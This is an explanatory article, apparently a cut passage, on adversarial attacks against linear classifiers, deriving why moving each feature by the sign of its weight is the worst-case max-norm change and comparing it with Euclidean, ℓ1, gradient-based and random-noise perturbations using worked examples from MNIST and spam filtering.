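# Attacking linear classifiers with the sign of their weights

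## Linear classifiers and the attacker who knows their weights

A linear classifier sorts inputs into classes by multiplying each feature of the input by a fixed weight and adding up the results. An email filter can work this way, with one feature for each word a message may contain, and so can a program that reads handwritten digits, with one feature for each pixel. Naive Bayes filters, maximum entropy models and support vector machines with linear kernels are all linear classifiers, as Lowd and Meek note in *Adversarial Learning* (2005).

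An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that a classifier gets its class wrong, though a person would still get it right. An attacker who knows a linear classifier's weights can find the most damaging small change without trial and error, by moving every feature the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stated this rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and argued that much larger neural networks fail under small changes for the same reason. That argument is a large part of why people still study such a simple model.

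### Score, boundary and margin

Take an image with only two pixels. Its features x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Let the weight vector be w = (3, −2), and add a constant b = −0.5, the bias. The score is

s = w·x + b = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5,

where w·x, the dot product, stands for "multiply each feature by its weight and add". A positive score puts the image in class +1 and a negative score in class −1. The image (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it lands in class +1.

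Brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening the second lowers it, because their weights have opposite signs. The rate of change is the same for every image, so adding 0.1 to the first pixel always raises the score by 0.3, whatever the second pixel's value. In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel can depend on all the others.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is exactly zero. With two features it is a straight line, here 3x₁ − 2x₂ = 0.5. With three features it is a plane, and with the 784 pixels of a small digit image it is a flat 783-dimensional surface defined by the same kind of equation.

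If an image x has true label y, either +1 or −1, its margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive exactly when the classifier is right. Suppose that (0.6, 0.4), which scores 0.5, belongs to class +1. Its margin is then 0.5. The image (0.2, 0.5), from class −1, scores −0.9, so its margin is 0.9 and the classifier is right again. A third image, (0.5, 0.3), is also from class −1 but scores 0.4, so its margin is −0.4 and the classifier is wrong.

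A margin is not yet a distance. Multiply w and b by ten, and every margin grows tenfold while the boundary stays where it was and no label changes. To find out how far an input lies from the boundary, one has to divide the margin by the size of the weight vector, and the right notion of "size" depends on how one measures the attacker's change. (Some textbooks reserve the word "margin" for that distance and call y(w·x + b) the functional margin.)

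Logistic regression turns a linear classifier's score s into a probability by passing it through the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 on the boundary. The image with score 0.5 gets a probability of 0.62 for class +1. The one with score −0.9 gets 0.29, which leaves 0.71 for class −1. In both cases the probability of the true class is σ of the margin.

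Training a logistic regression means choosing w and b to minimize the average loss over the training examples, where the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−margin)). The loss is 0.34 at a margin of 0.9, 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.91 at −0.4. A smaller margin always means a larger loss, so an attacker who wants to do the most damage only has to push the margin down. When there are more than two classes, softmax regression gives each class its own weight vector and score, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

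### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the term broadly, as an attack with full knowledge of the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (the settings fixed before training). An attacker needs far less than this against a linear classifier, because w and b determine every score. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and see the answers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know, for example, which features the model uses but not its weights.

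NIST concedes that the white-box assumption is very strong but defends it as a way to test systems against worst-case adversaries. Biggio and Roli (2017) also defend it in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, arguing that an attacker with perfect knowledge gives an upper bound on how far performance can fall.

Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the weights, but their own results weaken this objection considerably for linear classifiers. They considered an attacker who has one input from each class and can ask the classifier to label others. The attacker changes the first input into the second, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, and the direction of the flip reveals its sign. A binary search along this feature then finds a point almost on the boundary. The attacker takes one more step of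 known size away from the boundary and measures how far each of the other features has to move before the label flips back. This distance is inversely proportional to the size of the feature's weight.

This recovers all the weights to any desired accuracy, up to a common positive factor that doesn't affect the boundary. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. So for inputs like pixels, which can take many values, keeping the weights secret gives the defender some time and a chance to notice the queries, but little else.

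Features that are either on or off, such as the presence of a word, are harder for the attacker. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever flip the label is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The attacker doesn't need the full weights, however, because a simpler search always finds an input that gets past the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek tested this search on spam filters with almost 290,000 features. Against a naive Bayes filter, it took a median of 261,000 queries with a dictionary of 23,000 words, and about 25,000 with only the 1,000 most common words. In roughly a sixth of the naive Bayes runs, the attack failed because it never found a first word that affected the classification.

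### Measuring the size of a change

A sensible definition of an adversarial example has to limit the change to the input, because otherwise an attacker could just replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), Zhao defines an adversarial example as an input x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where the change δ has a size of at most ε, and treats both ε and the way of measuring size as part of the definition. A model can be robust under one measure of size but not under another.

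Such a measure is called a norm. Three norms matter for linear classifiers. The change δ = (3, −4, 0), in grey levels on three pixels, shows how they differ.

- The max norm, or ℓ∞, is the largest single entry, ignoring signs. Here it is 4.
- The Euclidean norm, or ℓ2, is ordinary distance: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.

If the attacker changes all three pixels by the full 4 levels, with δ = (4, −4, 4), the ℓ1 norm rises to 12 and the Euclidean norm to about 6.9, but the max norm is still 4. A max-norm limit of ε therefore lets the attacker change every feature by ε at once. In an image of 784 pixels, changing every pixel by ε gives a max norm of ε, a Euclidean norm of 28ε and an ℓ1 norm of 784ε.

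Biggio and Roli observe that limiting an attack by the max norm or the Euclidean norm leads to slight changes across the whole image, somewhat like a blur, whereas an ℓ1 limit leads to large changes to a few pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise. Zhao adds that neither the max norm nor the Euclidean norm perfectly models human perception. The ℓ1 norm can also measure the size of the weights. For the two-pixel classifier, ||w||₁ = 3 + 2 = 5.

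Besides limiting the norm, Biggio and Roli require each feature to stay within its legal range, so no pixel can become darker than black. The plain sign formula doesn't account for this, so an attacker who has to save the result as a real image loses part of the planned change wherever a pixel is already at the end of its scale.

We can either fix ε and look for the most harmful change of that size, or look for the smallest change that flips the label. Biggio and Roli regard the second approach, which is common in work on neural networks, as a poor test of security, because a real attacker who could make a larger change would do so. The choice matters little for a linear classifier. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the best direction is the same at every ε, and only the length of the step differs.

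### Two scales for pixels

Most digital images store each pixel's brightness in eight bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Programmers usually divide these values by 255 before training a classifier, so that black is 0 and white is 1. A linear classifier gives the same scores after this change if its weights are multiplied by 255. But the attack size ε must also be divided by 255, and a reader who confuses the two scales will misjudge the size of an attack by a factor of 255.

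To turn an ε on the 0-to-1 scale into grey levels, multiply by 255. An ε of 8/255, about 0.031, is eight grey levels out of 255. People often write the fraction out because it shows the number of levels directly. An ε of 0.25 comes to 63.75 grey levels, a quarter of the way from black to white. (A saved image holds only whole levels, so in practice the limit is 63.)

Some models use neither scale. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, with ε = 0.007, and explained that this equals one grey level after the network converts pixels to real numbers. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly two grey levels.

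### From spam filters to the sign formula

The first systematic attacks on linear classifiers targeted spam filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described filtering as a game between a naive Bayes filter and a spammer who knows all of its parameters. Such a filter adds up one contribution per feature, so the spammer looks for the easiest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. A year later, Lowd and Meek studied a spammer who has to learn about the filter by querying it. In their spam experiments each changed word counts as one unit, which amounts to an ℓ1 limit, and under such a limit the spammer does best by changing only the few words with the heaviest weights. Biggio and Roli tell this history with some irritation, because many later papers date the subject to 2014, when adversarial images for deep networks drew wide attention.

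The work on images began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples". The paper was mainly about deep networks, but it also tested three plain softmax classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each image, a numerical search looked for the change with the smallest Euclidean norm that produced a wrong label. The most accurate of the three linear models classified about 93% of its training images correctly. Changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.062 per pixel, or about 16 grey levels, reduced its accuracy to 0%, while random noise of size 0.1 caused errors on only 5% of images. Two networks with hidden layers failed at 0.058 and 0.065, so the linear model was about as fragile as they were. This was evidence against blaming the problem on the complexity of deep networks.

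Biggio, Corona and colleagues had come to a similar attack through security research in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), a paper that dates from 2013. They followed the gradient, the direction in which a classifier's score changes fastest. *AdversariaLib* (2016), a software library that grew out of this research, includes a demonstration in which gradient descent lowers the score of a handwritten 3 until a linear support vector machine labels it a 7. The gradient of a linear score is w, so this attack already used the weights to choose its direction. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues instead limited the max norm of the perturbation, and under that limit only the signs of the weights matter for the direction. The attack no longer needed a search and could be computed in one line of arithmetic. They tried it on a logistic regression that told 3s from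 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose to 99%.

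## Why the sign of the weights is the best direction

A max-norm limit caps the change to each feature but not the total change. An attacker can therefore choose the change to each feature separately, and each choice is easy when the classifier is linear.

### One feature at a time

Suppose the attacker adds a change δ to the input x. The change to feature i is δᵢ, and it may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The margin of the changed input is

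y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y w₁δ₁ + y w₂δ₂ + … + y wₙδₙ.

The attacker can't change the original margin, y(w·x + b). Each remaining term depends only on the change to one feature, and the limit on that change doesn't depend on the changes to the other features. So the attacker minimizes the margin by minimizing each term separately.

Take an input of class +1. If the weight wᵢ is positive, the term wᵢδᵢ is lowest when δᵢ = −ε. If wᵢ is negative, it is lowest when δᵢ = ε. Either way the term comes to −ε|wᵢ|. For an input of class −1, the attacker makes the opposite choices and does the same damage. A single formula covers all these cases:

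δᵢ = −ε y sign(wᵢ),

where sign(wᵢ) is 1 for a positive weight, −1 for a negative weight and 0 for a weight of zero. This is the sign perturbation. The damage over all features adds up to ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), so the margin falls by exactly ε||w||₁.

The two-pixel classifier with weights (3, −2) and bias −0.5 gives the image (0.6, 0.4), which belongs to class +1, a margin of 0.5. With ε = 0.05, the attacker darkens the first pixel to 0.55 and brightens the second to 0.45. The margin drops by 0.25 to 1.65 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.25. This drop equals ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, or 0.05 × 5.

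The allowed changes to this image fill a small square around it, and the worst change is at a corner. For an image of 784 pixels, the square becomes a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a number with more than 230 digits. That is too many to try, but the signs of the weights give the worst corner without a search.

The best direction doesn't depend on the sizes of the weights. A pixel with a weight of 0.001 moves as far as a pixel with a weight of 3, because the limit on the change applies to each pixel separately. An attacker who knows only the signs can therefore build the most damaging change, and needs the sizes only to calculate how far it will shift the classifier's score.

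The original derivation by Goodfellow and colleagues contains a small slip. It gives the best change as sign(w), without the factor ε, although ε reappears in the expression for the resulting shift in the score. Their formula has no minus sign because it is for an attacker who wants to raise the score.

### A bound that no attack can beat

Chan (2020), in *Min-Distance Attacks*, a lecture for a machine learning course at Purdue University, came at the problem from the other side and looked for the smallest max-norm change that puts an input on the decision boundary. The usual method from calculus, setting a derivative to zero, fails here because the max norm isn't differentiable. Chan used Hölder's inequality instead. For the max norm it reads

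|w·δ| ≤ ||w||₁ ||δ||∞.

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so |w·δ| is at most |w₁||δ₁| + … + |wₙ||δₙ|. No |δᵢ| is larger than ||δ||∞, so replacing every |δᵢ| with ||δ||∞ cannot lower this sum, and the result is ||w||₁ ||δ||∞. Therefore |w·δ| is at most ||w||₁ ||δ||∞.

Therefore, no change with a max norm of ε can move the score by more than ε||w||₁. The sign perturbation moves it by exactly that much, so it is optimal.

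The two steps also show when a change falls short of the bound. It falls short at the first step if some features push the score up while others push it down, and at the second if a feature with a nonzero weight moves by less than the full ε. A change that reaches the bound must be the sign perturbation, except on features with zero weight, where the attacker can make any change without affecting the score.

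### The smallest flipping ε

A correctly classified input reaches the boundary when it has lost its whole margin. Since an attack of size ε removes ε||w||₁, the smallest flipping ε is

y(w·x + b) / ||w||₁.

The image (0.6, 0.4) needs an ε of 0.5/5 = 0.1. The attack changes it to (0.5, 0.5), whose score is 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0. At any larger ε, the classifier gives the wrong label. The image (0.2, 0.5), from class −1, has a margin of 0.9 and needs an ε of 0.9/5 = 0.18. The attack brightens its first pixel to 0.38 and darkens its second to 0.32, which also brings the score to zero.

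This ratio is the distance from the input to the boundary in the max norm. Rescaling w and b together changes the margin but not this ratio.

With this formula, we can compute a linear classifier's robust accuracy without running an attack. One pass over the test images gives each image's margin, and dividing the margin by ||w||₁ gives the image's smallest flipping ε. The robust accuracy at any attack size is the share of images that the classifier gets right and whose smallest flipping ε is larger than that size. For most neural networks, by contrast, a failed attack leaves open whether a better one would have succeeded.

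### Ten features worked through

Karpathy (2015) gave a small numerical example in the blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. It uses a logistic regression with ten features, weights that are all 1 or −1, and no bias. To raise the score, the attacker changes every feature by 0.5.

| Feature | Input | Weight | Contribution to the score | Attacked input | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
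| 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | −4 | 1 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 9 | 5 | −1 | −5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The original contributions add up to −3. The logistic function turns this score into a probability of about 5% for class +1 and 95% for class −1. The attack raises each of the ten contributions by 0.5. This adds 5 to the score, bringing it to 2, and raises the probability of class +1 to 88%.

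The formula gives the same numbers without the table. The true class is −1, so the margin is 3, and ||w||₁ is 10. An attack with ε = 0.5 reduces the margin by 5, to −2. At ε = 3/10 = 0.3, the score is exactly 0 and the probability is 50%. Any larger ε flips the label, so Karpathy's 0.5 was more than necessary. For comparison, the input's features have an average absolute value of 2.3.

If the attacker gets the sign of one weight wrong in this example, that feature's contribution falls by 0.5 instead of rising by 0.5, so the final score is 1 lower. With one wrong sign, the score still reaches 1 and the attack succeeds. With two, it only reaches the boundary, and with three, it is −1 and the classifier still gives the right label.

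### Other limits on the change

The sign perturbation is the best change only because the attacker's limit is on the max norm. Under a Euclidean limit, a large change to one feature leaves less for the others. Because the limit applies to the sum of the squared changes, a feature's first small change uses up very little of it and each further step uses more. The attacker does best by changing every feature in proportion to its weight:

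δ = −ε y w / ||w||₂,

where ||w||₂ is the Euclidean norm of the weights. The margin falls by ε||w||₂.

An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to the features at ε, so the attacker lowers the margin most by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight. The margin then falls by ε times that absolute weight. The three attacks compare as follows on the image (0.6, 0.4), with weights (3, −2) and a margin of 0.5.

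| Limit | Best change at ε = 0.1 | Fall in margin | Smallest flipping ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Euclidean norm | (−0.083, 0.055) | 0.36 | 0.139 |
| ℓ1 norm | (−0.1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.167 |

The last column gives distances to the same boundary, but each is measured in a different norm, so the smaller value for the max norm doesn't mean that attack is stronger in any absolute sense.

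*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives a general solution that covers all three cases. It applies to every ℓp norm, which sums the pth powers of the entries' absolute values and takes the pth root. If q is the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1, the best change to feature i is proportional to sign(wᵢ)|wᵢ|^(q−1). For the max norm, q is 1 and the exponent is 0, so only the sign remains. For the Euclidean norm, q is 2 and the exponent is 1, so the change is proportional to the weight. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the change concentrates on the feature whose weight is largest in absolute value. If several weights tie for largest, the attacker can split the ℓ1 allowance among their features in any proportion. Zhao gives the matching distance to the boundary as |w·x + b| / ||w||_q for every p.

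In Karpathy's example all ten weights have the same size, so the sign perturbation is optimal under all three limits. Moving every feature by 0.3 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 0.95 and an ℓ1 norm of 3, both the smallest possible for a perturbation that reaches the boundary. The three attacks differ more when the weights vary more in size.

Chan proves in the lecture that sign(w) solves the max-norm problem, then adds that it isn't the optimal direction and that the Euclidean one is fastest. These statements are consistent because they measure the size of the perturbation differently. With two features, the sign perturbation always runs at 45 degrees to the axes, while the shortest straight line to the boundary runs along w. So w is faster per unit of Euclidean distance, but sign(w) is faster per unit of the largest change to any feature.

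For the same reason, the sign attack can look weak when it is measured with the wrong norm. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) compared three attacks on a small neural network at equal Euclidean size, and the sign attack did clearly worse than the other two, which were designed for the Euclidean norm.

### Keeping pixels between black and white

If every pixel has to stay between 0 and 1, pixel i can fall by at most the smaller of ε and xᵢ, and rise by at most the smaller of ε and 1 − xᵢ. These limits apply to each pixel separately, so the argument from the derivation still holds. The most damaging attack therefore still moves each pixel in the harmful direction until it has changed by ε or reached 0 or 1. Adding the plain sign perturbation and then clipping the result, by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, gives exactly the same image.

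The attack does less damage when clipping stops a pixel short of ε, because each pixel lowers the margin by |wᵢ| times the distance it actually moves. In the two-pixel classifier, the image (1, 0.95), from class +1, has a score of 3 − 1.9 − 0.5 = 0.6. Without clipping, its smallest flipping ε would be 0.6/5 = 0.12. But the second pixel can only rise by 0.05, which takes 0.1 off the margin. The first pixel has to remove the other 0.5 by falling 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167, so that is the smallest flipping ε for legal images. Dividing the margin by ||w||₁ still gives a lower bound, which is exact when no pixel runs out of room. Some images may have no flipping ε at all, because their margin stays positive even when every pixel has moved as far as it can.

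Under the Euclidean and ℓ1 limits, the best attack also has to redistribute the change that clipping removes. When a Euclidean attacker clips a pixel, part of the allowance is left over, and using it on other pixels would do more damage. An ℓ1 attacker whose most heavily weighted pixel reaches black or white should move on to the next most heavily weighted one. Under the max norm, clipping is enough, because every pixel is already allowed the full ε.

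Rules that tie features together are harder to handle. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of credit scoring, where debt, income and the ratio between them have to agree. An attacker who changes the debt also has to change the ratio, even if the ratio's weight makes that change unhelpful. The sign formula chooses each feature's change separately, so it may produce an application that no real person could submit. Finding the best valid change takes an optimization method.

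### One change for a whole class

The formula −ε y sign(w) depends on the label y but not on the input x. As long as clipping doesn't interfere, the same change is therefore the worst one for every image of class +1, and its negative is the worst one for every image of class −1. The attacker can compute the pattern once, before seeing any image, and add it to any image with the sign that matches the image's class.

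For the other norms too, the direction to the boundary depends only on which side of it the input lies. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) takes this from a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis about the nearest point on a flat surface. Clipping changes this slightly, because bright and dark pixels have different amounts of room to get brighter or darker. The attacker can still add the same pattern to every image and clip afterwards, but the changes that survive will vary from image to image.

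Nishad and colleagues call a change that works on many inputs a universal perturbation. An individual perturbation is computed for a single input. Against a two-class linear classifier without clipping or rules that tie features together, individual perturbations work no better than universal ones, but they can work much better against other models. When Nishad and colleagues attacked a neural network that classifies loan applications, under such rules, their universal perturbation flipped the classification of only 2.9% of unseen applications, while individual ones flipped 45%.

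No single change added to every image can move both classes of a two-class linear classifier toward the boundary. A change that lowers the score of one image lowers the score of every image by the same amount, which moves class +1 closer to the boundary and class −1 further away.

### More than two classes

A linear classifier with several classes has a weight vector w_j and a score s_j for each class j, and it chooses the class with the highest score. Let y now stand for the true class. The classifier prefers class j to class y as soon as s_j − s_y is positive. This difference is itself a linear score, with weights w_j − w_y, so the two-class result applies to it directly. The fastest way to lift class j above class y is to move every feature by ε in the direction sign(w_j − w_y), and the smallest ε that brings the two level is

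(s_y − s_j) / ||w_y − w_j||₁.

An attacker who will accept any wrong label computes this ε for every rival class and takes the smallest. Huang and colleagues derived the rule for a linear approximation to a neural network's outputs, but it is exact for the scores of a linear classifier. They also addressed the possibility that class j overtakes the true class but doesn't win, because a third class has risen faster. That third class would have overtaken the true class earlier, at a smaller ε, so the minimum over all rivals is still correct.

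The nearest other class is not always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose an image of a 3 scores 2.0 for class 3, 1.6 for class 5 and 1.0 for class 8, and the ℓ1 norm of the weight difference is 2 between classes 3 and 5 but 10 between classes 3 and 8. Reaching class 5 takes an ε of 0.4/2 = 0.2, while reaching class 8 takes only 1.0/10 = 0.1.

The best direction can now depend on the size of the attack. In this example, an attacker with ε = 0.05 who wants to bring some rival as close as possible to the true class should push towards class 5. That leaves class 5 behind by 0.3, whereas pushing towards class 8 would leave class 8 behind by 0.5. Above ε = 0.075, class 8 is the better target. The best target also depends on the image's scores, so one pattern may no longer be best for a whole class, and the attacker may need a different one for each rival.

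Karpathy's experiments on photographs used a simpler method, adding a fraction of the target class's weights to the image. This raises the target's score as fast as possible under a Euclidean limit on the change, but it ignores the effect on the current class's score. Using the target's weights minus the current class's weights closes the gap between the two scores faster, unless that difference points in the same direction as the target's weights.

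### When the gradient gives the exact answer

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, extends the attack to any model whose loss has a gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. The attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign:

δ = ε sign(∇ₓ loss).

For logistic regression, where the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), the gradient is

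∇ₓ loss = −y σ(−margin) w.

The factor σ(−margin) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. It varies between inputs and can be tiny when the model is confident, but it is always positive, so it doesn't affect the signs in the gradient. Those signs are given by −y sign(w), so the method reproduces the sign perturbation. The loss always rises as the margin falls, so for any ε, the change that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call the method exact for logistic regression.

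The gradient gives the exact worst-case direction, but a straight-line estimate of the loss from the gradient is only approximate. For the two-pixel image with margin 0.5, the loss is 0.474, and the estimated loss after an attack with ε = 0.1 is 0.663. The attack actually reduces the margin to 0 and raises the loss to 0.693. The exact worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−(margin − ε||w||₁))). Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, derive this expression for any norm by replacing ||w||₁ with the corresponding dual norm of the weights.

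The signs of the weights also give the best direction for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which people use to train support vector machines. The worst-case loss is max(0, 1 − margin + ε||w||₁), but the gradient method can miss it. Where the margin is above 1, the hinge loss is flat, so its gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction, even though the signs of the weights still do.

With more than two classes, the gradient method is not exact even for some linear models. The loss in softmax regression depends on the scores of all the wrong classes, and each wrong class has its own best direction. Shen and colleagues find no closed formula for the worst case, only an upper bound that treats every wrong class's score as if it could rise by its maximum at the same time. They do get an exact formula for the multiclass hinge loss, which depends only on the highest-scoring wrong class.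 The gradient method may still work very well on softmax regression in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 against a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, trained on the ten MNIST digits, and produced an error rate of 99.9%.

For nonlinear models, the method uses a linear approximation of the loss around the original input. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that for a smooth loss, the result falls short of the best attack by an amount of order ε². Halving ε therefore cuts the possible shortfall to about a quarter, but the shortfall may still be large at the ε an attacker uses. The slope can change as the input moves away from the original, so changing a pixel may raise the loss at first and then lower it.

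In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from an MIT course, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) discourage using the single-step method on deep networks for this reason. They recommend projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and clips the result so that no feature is more than ε from its original value. Against logistic regression, the extra steps don't help. The gradient's signs never change, so every step goes in the same direction and the attack ends at the same corner of the box as the single-step method.

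### Handwritten 3s and 7s

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Applying the sign perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

The algebra shows that the direction is optimal, but it doesn't determine how large a trained model's margins are compared with ||w||₁. In the experiment, an error rate of 99% at ε = 0.25 means that about 99% of the images had a margin below 0.25||w||₁, including the few that the model already got wrong. The experiment used a single attack size, so it doesn't show how many images would have been misclassified at ε = 0.1 or 0.05.

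The 99% error rate is also far worse than guessing. Tossing a coin to choose between 3 and 7 would be wrong about half the time, so a change that destroyed the information in the images would push the error rate towards 50%. Here the classifier mislabels almost every image, so anyone who knew that every image had been attacked could recover nearly all the right answers by swapping the two labels.

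Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the weights and their signs as images. They remarked that a person wouldn't easily recognise the pattern of signs as related to the difference between a 3 and a 7, even though the model was simple and fitted the data well. This is partly because taking signs makes a pixel with almost no weight as prominent as the most important pixel.

Clipping pixels to the range from 0 to 1 would matter a good deal on MNIST, because most of its pixels are already close to one of those limits. A black background pixel can only be made brighter, which helps the attack only on images of class −1 if the pixel's weight is positive, and only on images of class +1 if it is negative. The error rate at ε = 0.25 could therefore be lower than 99% if the attacker had to keep pixels within this range.

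## How small changes add up across many features

The sign perturbation lowers the margin by ε||w||₁, where ||w||₁ is a sum with one term per feature. If the n weights have an average absolute value of m, the margin falls by εmn. Because ε does not depend on n, this fall grows in proportion to the number of features when m stays the same.

If an attacker changes every pixel of a 784-pixel digit by one grey level, or 1/255, the score moves by 784m/255, or about 3m, which is as much as turning three pixels of average weight from black to white. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. Changing every feature by one grey level moves the score by about 590m.

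Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. An eight-bit image discards any detail finer than one grey level, so they reasoned that a sensible classifier should give the same answer when every change is smaller than that. A linear classifier can't do this in general, because tiny changes add up across many features. They called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The classifier responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even if other signals are much stronger.

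### Random noise of the same size

Most changes of size ε have far less effect. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each feature and raises it by ε on heads and lowers it by ε on tails. The score changes by

ε(±w₁ ± w₂ ± … ± wₙ),

with a random sign in front of each weight. The average change is zero. The coin tosses are independent, so the variances of the terms add up to ε²(w₁² + … + wₙ²), and the standard deviation is ε||w||₂.

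The sign perturbation moves the score by ε||w||₁. Independent random noise with standard deviation ε in each feature changes the score with a standard deviation of ε||w||₂, so the attacker's advantage over random noise is the ratio ||w||₁/||w||₂. This ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and reaches its maximum of √n if all n weights have the same nonzero absolute value.

| Weights | Advantage at n = 784 | Advantage at n = 150,528 |
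|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 28 | 388 |
| In a random direction | 22 | 310 |
| One weight 1,000 times as large as each of the others | 1.8 | 141 |
| A single nonzero weight | 1 | 1 |

With a single nonzero weight, the attacker gains little from knowing the sign, because a random guess picks the harmful direction half the time. The third row shows that the advantage can still be large when one weight is much larger than each of the others, if there are enough features. The large weight exceeds the sum of all the others at n = 784, but at n = 150,528 the small weights add up to about 150 times the large one.

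*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that the same ratio applies when each feature changes by a random amount between −ε and ε. To flip a linear classifier's label with a given small probability, this noise needs an ε about ||w||₁/||w||₂ times the smallest ε that can flip the label, up to constants that depend only on the chosen probability. The paper also shows that the ratio approaches about 0.8√n for a weight vector in a random direction, which gives the second row of the table.

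Consider a classifier with 784 weights of equal size and an image whose label flips once the sign perturbation reaches ε = 0.05. Random noise that sets the sign of each pixel's change by coin toss could produce the same perturbation, but it is only one of 2⁷⁸⁴ possible patterns. Noise of size 0.05 would have to move the classifier's score 28 standard deviations from its average to flip the label. To flip it once in a hundred tries, the noise would need a size of about 0.6, which is twelve times the attacker's ε and more than half the range from black to white.

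For the same reason, random noise is a poor substitute for attacked images in training. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two using a maxout network, a type of neural network, and the MNIST digits. Without any defence, the network misclassified 89.4% of images attacked with the fast gradient sign method. The error rate was 86.2% after training on images with random ±ε noise, 90.4% after training with noise spread evenly between −ε and ε, and 17.9% after training on attacked images.

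### The gap in Euclidean distance

The first proof of a gap of this kind used the Euclidean norm. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared each input's distance to the decision boundary with the greatest length at which a change in a random direction flips the label with a probability of at most p. They proved that for a linear classifier and any p below 1/12, the second distance is between √n/√(2 ln(2/p)) and √n/√(1 − 12p) times the first. At p = 0.01, these limits are about 0.31√n and 1.07√n.

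This result holds whatever the weights are, because Euclidean distance treats all directions alike. Even a classifier with a single nonzero weight is about √n times more sensitive to an attack than to random noise of the same length. The attacker can put the whole change into the one feature that the classifier uses, while the noise spreads over all n features.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with square images that each contain one line, vertical in class +1 and horizontal in class −1. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in class +1 and darker by a in class −1. No linear classifier can separate the two classes by the direction of the line alone, but one that adds up all the pixels labels every image correctly by its overall brightness. They set a to 0.1/√n, so every image is 0.1 from this classifier's boundary, however many pixels it has.

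At n = 2,500, an image has 50 by 50 pixels and a is 0.002, about half a grey level. An attacker can bring an image to the boundary by changing each pixel by that amount, and a person would still see the same line. By the theorem, random noise has to be at least 15 times longer to flip the label with 1% probability, and a normal approximation gives an actual factor of about 21.

A similar gap appears on real digits. A linear support vector machine that told 4s from 5s had a test error of 7% on images scaled to a Euclidean length of 1. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08, while random noise could reach an average length of 0.97, about 12 times as long, before it flipped more than 1% of labels. The normal approximation predicts this factor for 784 pixels. The nearest image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average, so the classifier tolerated random noise longer than that distance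 but failed under an attack one ninth as long.

### The ordinary score grows too

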